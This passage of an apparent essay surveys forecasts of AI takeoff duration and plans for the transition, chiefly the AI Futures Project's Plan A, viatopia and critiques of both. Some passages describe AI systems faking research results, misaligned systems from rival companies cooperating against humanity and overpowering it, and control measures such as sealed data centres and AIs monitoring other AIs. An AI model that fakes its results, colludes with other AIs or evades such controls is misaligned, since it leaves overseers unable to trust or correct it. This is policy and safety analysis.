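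*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes its evidence from real work at OpenAI and Google. Forecasters often extrapolate from METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. But a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and most real work is messier than that. At OpenAI, the length of real task that AI could finish 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than that chart or *AI 2027* would have predicted. The essay has little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so it can't rule out faster progress there. Its evidence is also mostly about when takeoff will begin. It bears on duration only if the messy parts of research stay hard after AI has mastered the tidy ones. That is quite plausible, and the messy parts would then limit how fast research could go.

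Another argument for a long takeoff is that today's AI learns slowly, because developers mostly have to train a new model to add a new skill. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* suggests that AI could start improving itself between 2028 and 2032 and still depend on this slow cycle. Growth in computing power would be slowing by then, so the cycle wouldn't become a thousand times faster until around 2050, when automated industry had built enormously more chips. The essay presents this timeline as an upper limit, because someone could at any time invent an AI that learns quickly, and it could run on all the existing chips.

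### The slow-spread view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect its large effects to take decades no matter how quickly the models improve. Firms have to reorganise their work around a new tool before they get much out of it. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rebuilt the buildings, which had been laid out around a central steam engine. In fields where mistakes can kill people, regulators and customers slow adoption further.

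In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts that new technologies spread slowly, but doubts that AI will take as long as earlier ones did. He says that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal-computer companies at the same stage, and that regulation delayed even Waymo, the driverless taxi company, by only about five years. He estimates both the diffusion gap (the third row below) and how fast AI itself will improve. All four estimates start from the day AI can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs.

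| Years until | 25% chance it takes less than | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| AI could produce a century's worth of technology in a year | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| AI actually does half of knowledge work | 3 | 10 | He gives no figure |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 | 10 | 50 |

Alexander bases the first row partly on chess and Go, where machines needed only a few years to go from beating professionals to beating everyone. The second row gives a longer time because inventors usually need many people to use and tinker with one generation of technology before they can find the next. Even a brilliant AI might have to wait for people to do this. He describes the last row as a rough combination of the others.

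The slow-spread view is therefore weak evidence about how long takeoff will last inside a laboratory, which has no customers to persuade and few rules to satisfy. It is better evidence about the length of the transition period. It also bears on how decisive a takeoff would be, because an AI company whose systems are very capable but hardly used outside the company still depends on other people's factories, power stations and soldiers.

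### How far ahead the leader would be

At a talk in 2026, Kokotajlo asked about a hundred people, about 40 per cent of them from leading AI companies, how big a lead the first company to fully automate its research would have. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answer was about three months. When he asked how much of that lead the company would give up to proceed more safely, the typical answer was a third. A show of hands is weak evidence, but many of those voting had inside knowledge of at least one of the companies.

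The advantage of a three-month lead depends on the shape of the takeoff. In the example with six doublings, if each takes 70 per cent as long as the last, a rival three months behind has completed fewer than half of them when the leader finishes, and the leader's AI is about 11 times as capable. If every doubling takes equally long, the leader's AI is twice as capable. If each takes 20 per cent longer than the last, it is only about a third more capable. Because r is uncertain, it is also uncertain whether anyone will be left to bargain with the winner.

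Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe, and maybe the model itself. Theft could narrow the company's lead, which would make it less likely that a single company dominates but would also give the leader less room to slow down. Kokotajlo himself wrote in December 2025 that he didn't expect any company to get as far ahead as the fictional leader in *AI 2027*.

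OpenAI and Anthropic have now each published a loss curve, but the curves are a poor guide to which company is ahead because each company uses its own test data and its own way of splitting text into pieces. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers the scores not directly comparable. If the companies scored their models on the same secret text, split the same way, outsiders would have a much better idea of the gap.

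The gap between the laboratories and everybody else is better documented. Three of the models behind Anthropic's acceleration finished training between July and October 2026, and all three were still unreleased when METR reported in November. OpenAI also has an internal model beyond GPT-6.2. Anyone who looked only at public models could have argued that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump. Governments and the public may therefore be a few months behind what the companies can do, which is a large part of a nine-month takeoff. This isn't evidence that one company is pulling away from the others, since at least two of them hold models back.

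A takeoff could be decisive even if the leading companies are closely matched. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra's expectation that the AI systems emerging from such a feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". She is comparing AI with humanity, not one company with another. Rival companies can limit each other's power if their AI systems obey them, but the number of companies may matter little if the systems are misaligned, because systems from different companies could decide to cooperate.

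### Months, years or decades

Davidson's toy model gives a takeoff of less than a year if software is enough. Cotra, also in Mother Jones, says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though this depends on a simple reading of the evidence. Lifland's estimates from December 2025 are in the middle, with a 40 per cent chance of a takeoff that lasts longer than three years or never reaches superintelligence. Alexander's median of four years is close to this, although he counts from AI that can do most knowledge work rather than AI research. Longer estimates include a takeoff of around twenty years, and some people doubt that there will be one at all.

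Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Alexander gives a median of four years for beating the best humans in most fields and ten for a century's worth of technology in a year, and people have called both "superintelligence". Most of the rest is about whether research is short of ideas or experiments. If ideas are scarce, millions of AI researchers can speed everything up, but if experiments are, most of them will be waiting for chips. METR's findings favour a shorter takeoff, since they show that AI can already raise the overall pace, but they can't show how far that will go. Mowshowitz warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can enormously change when things happen.

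Lifland's figures predate METR's study, and he would probably give shorter durations now, because in his group's model earlier takeoffs tend to be faster. Even on the old figures, an institution that takes three years to set up would have at least a 60 per cent chance of coming too late if work on it began only at the start of takeoff.

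## What a plan for the transition contains

People who start building an institution years before takeoff have to choose which one, and that choice depends on where they want society to go. Writers offer three kinds of plan. Some describe an end state, which is a complete picture of a good world. Others describe a waypoint, a condition worth reaching because many good worlds are accessible from it. A few lay out a sequence of steps, with dates and the parties that have to act.

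### Pictures of the end

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, sorts existing visions of life after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) into five overlapping groups. It finds that most of them skip the transition, the years when AI is taking over AI research, the institutions for cooperation are half built and nobody has settled who holds power. Choices made in those years will determine which future people get, so most of these visions omit the part people could act on.

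One group of visions relies on abundance. If everybody is about to become enormously rich, people who fight over shares risk more than they could gain. But these visions leave unexplained what would stop people from fighting for advantage just before the wealth arrives. Another group would let each community live by its own values and protect people mainly through the right to leave. Enforcing that right would require an authority that nobody could leave.

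The clearest end state in the survey is the "cosmic bargain", in which humanity makes a single deal with the AI systems that succeed it, keeping a limited part of the universe and leaving the rest to them. This works only if the AIs are willing to make a deal, humanity's share is large enough for people to flourish, and something keeps the AIs to their promise.

The size of the share is the easy condition to meet, because the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, or about twelve for every person alive. The other two conditions are much harder, and both depend on the transition, since people have leverage over AI only while it still depends on them for something. Working backwards from an end state can therefore show what people need to secure early, even if the description of that end state includes no steps for reaching it.

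### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill writes that people since Plato have confidently designed perfect societies that later generations found appalling, and he expects any utopia designed today to fare no better. He would instead aim for viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. Similarly, someone lost in the wilderness may not know where to go but can still climb to higher ground and look around.

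MacAskill and Toby Ord had earlier proposed one version of viatopia, the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take its time to work out what a good society would be. Other arrangements could also qualify as viatopia.

MacAskill also rejects the view that people should do without a destination. Karl Popper called this approach piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly later called it protopianism. It means finding the most urgent problems and solving them one at a time. Popper thought that people agree more easily about what is intolerable than about what is ideal, and that small reforms are easier to correct if they fail. MacAskill sees a lot of merit in this. But he expects many huge problems to arrive at once during the transition, and thinks people will need some larger aim to decide which to tackle first. Without one, they might also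 take quick gains at the expense of the long term.

MacAskill adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls to describe what viatopia would contain. Rawls held that rational people want certain things, such as health and freedom of thought, whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that some things likewise benefit a society whatever future it is aiming for. His provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. Viatopia should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

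This is definite enough to guide some decisions but not others. Suppose a government can either sell other star systems outright or lease them for fifty years. A utopian would pick whichever option fitted their final design. A piecemeal engineer might ignore the choice because nobody is suffering from it yet. Someone aiming for viatopia would choose the lease because it lets later generations change their minds.

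Viatopia is less helpful with MacAskill's own example of whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Technology and safety are both on his list, and he doesn't say how much of one is worth giving up for the other. His concern for keeping futures open favours caution, because extinction can't be reversed, whereas a late cure still helps the people alive when it arrives. But a government can't work out from this how long to wait, and Bostrom's calculations about pauses show how much the answer depends on whose lives count.

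Two of MacAskill's conditions are also in tension, because an arrangement that nobody can easily overturn is a mild form of lock-in, even if its purpose is to keep options open. Constitutions usually deal with this by allowing amendments, but somebody still has to decide how hard they should be to amend. Yudkowsky ran into the same problem when he designed his procedure for extrapolating humanity's wishes. So far, viatopia is more useful for testing other proposals than as a proposal itself.

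### Plan A, step by step

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) gives the most detailed sequence of steps, describing a future the group calls Plan A. Its six authors think most AI policy proposals fail "scenario scrutiny", meaning that anyone who tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which the proposal succeeds will struggle, or will discover side effects that its supporters don't mention. So the group wrote such a story for its own proposal. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, notes that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth.

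Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it assumes the American government makes only good choices. It also assumes that everyone else follows their own interests and cheats when that benefits them.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared limit on AI ability, at the same time and by the same amount |
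| 2033 | The US government starts paying every citizen a dividend |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at about the level of the best human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs |
| About 2040 | Governments give aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after |

Only the United States and China have to agree at first. China has reason to agree because it shares American fears about AI and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. Other countries that have large AI programmes or help make chips join later, and get access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Each country regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing.

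Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design the chips and few factories make them. They then track down the existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The group estimates this would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. All the chips go to licensed data centres, where inspectors from both countries can see what the machines are doing.

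Some of the inspection equipment doesn't exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to get ready. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is slightly more cautious and estimates that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Verification would require special hardware in the data centres and a shared facility that both sides trust to run checks without revealing secrets. The cost is small by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware at under $10 billion and the increase in the price of each new data centre at up to 1 per cent.

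Each country enforces the deal by threatening to disable the other's AI chips, knowing that the other would respond in kind. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either government stop them. If the deal collapsed, the countries would also destroy the data centres built since it began, because otherwise the race would resume with ten or a hundred times as much computing power and lead to an even faster takeoff than the one the deal had prevented.

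The plan doesn't slow AI as much as possible, because the group behind it expects the agreement to break down eventually. Arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. China might also hide the missing 1.5 per cent of chips and use them to build its own superintelligence, which the group thinks would take more than a decade. Meanwhile, ordinary chips and algorithms would keep improving until a dangerous AI could run on equipment small enough to hide.

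In this plan, both countries move quickly to AI at the level of top human experts, then pause development and use that AI to work on alignment. The AIs don't have to be trustworthy at first, because they work in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do. Researchers first get the AIs to stop faking their results, and only then rely on them for the harder work. The pause can last until alignment is solved.

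### Power and income under Plan A

The plan spreads power by letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Developers must publish everything about their research, including which values they train into their models, but not the finished models themselves. It would then be hard for a chief executive to give an AI secret loyalties, and customers could switch to an equally good rival.

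Plan A ends with the two governments deferring to AIs, after a decade spent making that safe. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AIs are fully aligned, the governments give them the final say over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. A president still makes day-to-day decisions, but an AI controls the missiles and can refuse an order to launch them for no reason or in support of a coup. Alexander says the AIs could then take until 2100 to build superintelligence if they thought they needed to.

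It also covers what people will live on when AI does most of the work, a question Altman left open. The dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. These sums are hard to accept as stated. The second is 64 times the first, but the plan limits the economy to doubling each year, or growing fourfold over the two years. The rest would have to come from a larger share of national income or from how the scenario measures the dividend, which it ties to the amount of computing power.

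The limit on growth is meant to preserve the balance of power between countries. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and the United States could then overpower China. Under the plan, countries also confine the fastest-growing industries to special zones that all of them can monitor.

Hardly anybody involved expects all this to happen. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo gives a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. The chance that a plan of this kind is carried out without catastrophe is therefore between 4 and 17 per cent.

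The AI Futures Project's launch post nevertheless calls the plan plausible enough to aim for. Alexander takes his argument for publishing it from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that the people who have a workable plan ready when the crisis comes get their way.

### Whether superintelligence is near

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz collects replies to the plan. The objection he hears most often is that nobody needs to slow down something that isn't coming soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz disagrees, but accepts that anyone who shares Lee's view should oppose the plan, because it would then have downsides and no benefits.

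The evidence since July, above all METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, makes it more likely that takeoff will start early. This evidence doesn't refute Lee, who doubts how much a superintelligence could do once it exists.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin can't tell which side is right. He suggests that they agree now on a set of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or an engineered super-pandemic. If enough of these happened within some period, both sides would become much more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and who would honour it, since people have crossed earlier red lines without much thought. The choice of events is also a problem, since an AI takeoff inside a few laboratories could be over before unemployment rose.

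The writer Maxwell Tabarrok objects from the opposite direction, asking what anyone could have learned by pausing in 2023 that would have made Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model from 2026, safer. Thomas Larsen replies that under Plan A, AI development moves fast until AI matches top experts and pauses only then. This largely answers the objection, because researchers would then have the systems they need to study.

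People who are unsure about superintelligence can still support the first steps. Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, thinks that verification and openness would achieve a good deal even if governments did the rest badly or not at all. Developing inspection equipment doesn't commit anyone to a slowdown, so it is close to a "no regret" measure.

### Whether governments would agree

Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed for the good of humanity. Kokotajlo partly accepts this, but says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still worth recommending what would actually be good, even to people who probably won't listen.

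*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong essay, gives more specific reasons for doubt. It puts America's lead in AI at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident, rising power may not believe it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid ruin. A co-author of Plan A replied that if China does catch up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both countries have to want a deal at the same time. Another critic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks China would accept equality but never a treaty that made American superiority permanent. If Washington insisted on staying ahead, there might be no terms both could accept.

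The same essay calls Plan A only half a deal because it has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job in 2031. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic argues that real agreements exist to replace this kind of bargaining with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to. The author replied that openness and a mutual threat would still be better than what exists now, and that the group would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, which concedes most of the point. Lawyers could also draft a dispute procedure now, whoever turns out to be ahead in 2029.

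Kokotajlo models the deal on the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two had been close to enemies, and Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, yet hundreds of officials worked together every day to win the war. He expects Plan A to look more like that than like a treaty that leaders sign before going home. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. For a similar alliance to form, both governments would have to fear AI about as much as they feared Germany, ideally before AI did comparable damage.

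Mowshowitz thinks politics can change quickly. In January 2020 almost nobody expected governments to close most businesses and hand out trillions of dollars, but within a few months they had. This is good evidence that governments can take drastic action at home, but weaker evidence that rivals will cooperate, since countries competed for masks and vaccines during the pandemic. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects those regulations to slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American work.

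### Whether the enforcement is safe

The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that the proposals are meant to prevent tyranny, but calls them a recipe for authoritarianism. Alexander answers in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that governments already regulate many products this way. American factories that make the anxiety drug Xanax, and the pharmacies that buy it, have to register with the government and submit to inspections. Few people think this has turned the country into a police state, and a month's supply still costs only about $14.

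The comparison works for chip factories but not for data centres. Inspectors who count pills learn little about anyone's life, but a government that can read what passes through AI systems could learn nearly everything about people who rely on AI for their work, politics and private problems. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan allows only limited computing power for services that must delete what users write. There could be a million chips under no privacy rule for every chip under the strictest one. The author who replied said that the plan would still work with far more private computing, and that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or one government controlled AI. But although each government has a rival checking that it obeys the limits on AI, nothing in the plan forces it to respect privacy once the monitoring equipment is in place. A commenter added that the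 governments in charge could agree to keep the inspections and drop the protections for everyone else.

The mutual threat may not be stable either. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* discusses the plan's proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where they would be easy to destroy. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that survive a first strike. Data centres wouldn't survive one, so in a crisis each side would be tempted to strike or seize them before it lost its own. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but there is no comparable way to detect that a rival has begun a forbidden takeoff, so governments would probably have to rely on experts who disagree. A country whose economy depended less on AI might also destroy everybody's chips simply to gain an advantage.

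Some critics would prefer a complete halt, which the scenario calls Plan S. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that frightens leaders into stopping. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, one author said Plan S might even be better. The group mainly worries that a ban with no benefits to share would collapse sooner. If it did, a small secret project could matter far more than under Plan A, because nobody else would have advanced AI to counter it.

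### What governments have proposed

In a statement on 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it will use the year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Semafor mentioned in July that China's top diplomat had spoken of speeding up work on a global organisation for AI cooperation.

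These proposals show that states have begun to plan, though mostly for oversight of the technology. The compact's four subjects don't include what people will live on, how to divide power between countries, or what happens to a government that breaks its commitments. Its central principle would also rule out the last stage of Plan A, in which an AI can overrule a president about nuclear weapons. People who think humans should keep that power permanently will see this as an advantage. From the standpoint of viatopia, it is risky to write "always" into an agreement before anyone has seen an aligned superintelligence.

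### If takeoff lasted three months

A cosmic bargain can't be late, because nobody is building anything that has to be ready. For the same reason, it would do little during a three-month takeoff unless people had prepared beforehand. People would have almost no time to gain leverage over the AIs, so whether they got a share would depend mostly on the character that developers had already given the AIs.

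Most of viatopia would also have to wait, because nobody can redesign public debate or teach a population to reflect on its values in three months. But one part of it is a simple rule against making anything permanent, and whoever is in control after takeoff could follow that rule from the first day. Developers could write it into their models' instructions now, and it would be useful whether an AI or a person advised by one ended up in control.

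A working deal under Plan A is meant to prevent a three-month takeoff, so the danger is that one begins while governments are still preparing. If inspection equipment takes one to two years to develop, work on it has to start 9 to 21 months before such a takeoff begins for it to be ready by the end. In the scenario, the two countries reach agreement in 2029, but the group that wrote it now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. On that forecast, a three-month takeoff could be over before the negotiations began.

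The two governments could still order their largest data centres to shut down and use satellite images as a rough check on each other. That would be an emergency version of Plan S, with no dividend, no shared research and little reason for either side to keep it up. Laws passed beforehand would help more. Kokotajlo wants the United States to require AI companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power for customers and only 20 per cent for research. If companies obeyed it, this limit would slow a takeoff from the first day without needing China's consent.

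The alignment work would suffer most. AIs that think a hundred times as fast as people would each do 25 years of thinking in three months, but researchers would still have to find out whether they could trust the AIs, and might have to stop and retrain them several times. Kokotajlo thinks even a billion aligned AIs working at that speed might need a few years.

The Manchester Compact would be the easiest to miss altogether, because G20 leaders normally meet once a year and a three-month takeoff could begin and end between two summits. That would leave only the disclosure rules and independent checks that individual countries had already put into law. Burnham has indicated that a British AI bill should wait until countries have agreed on the principles.
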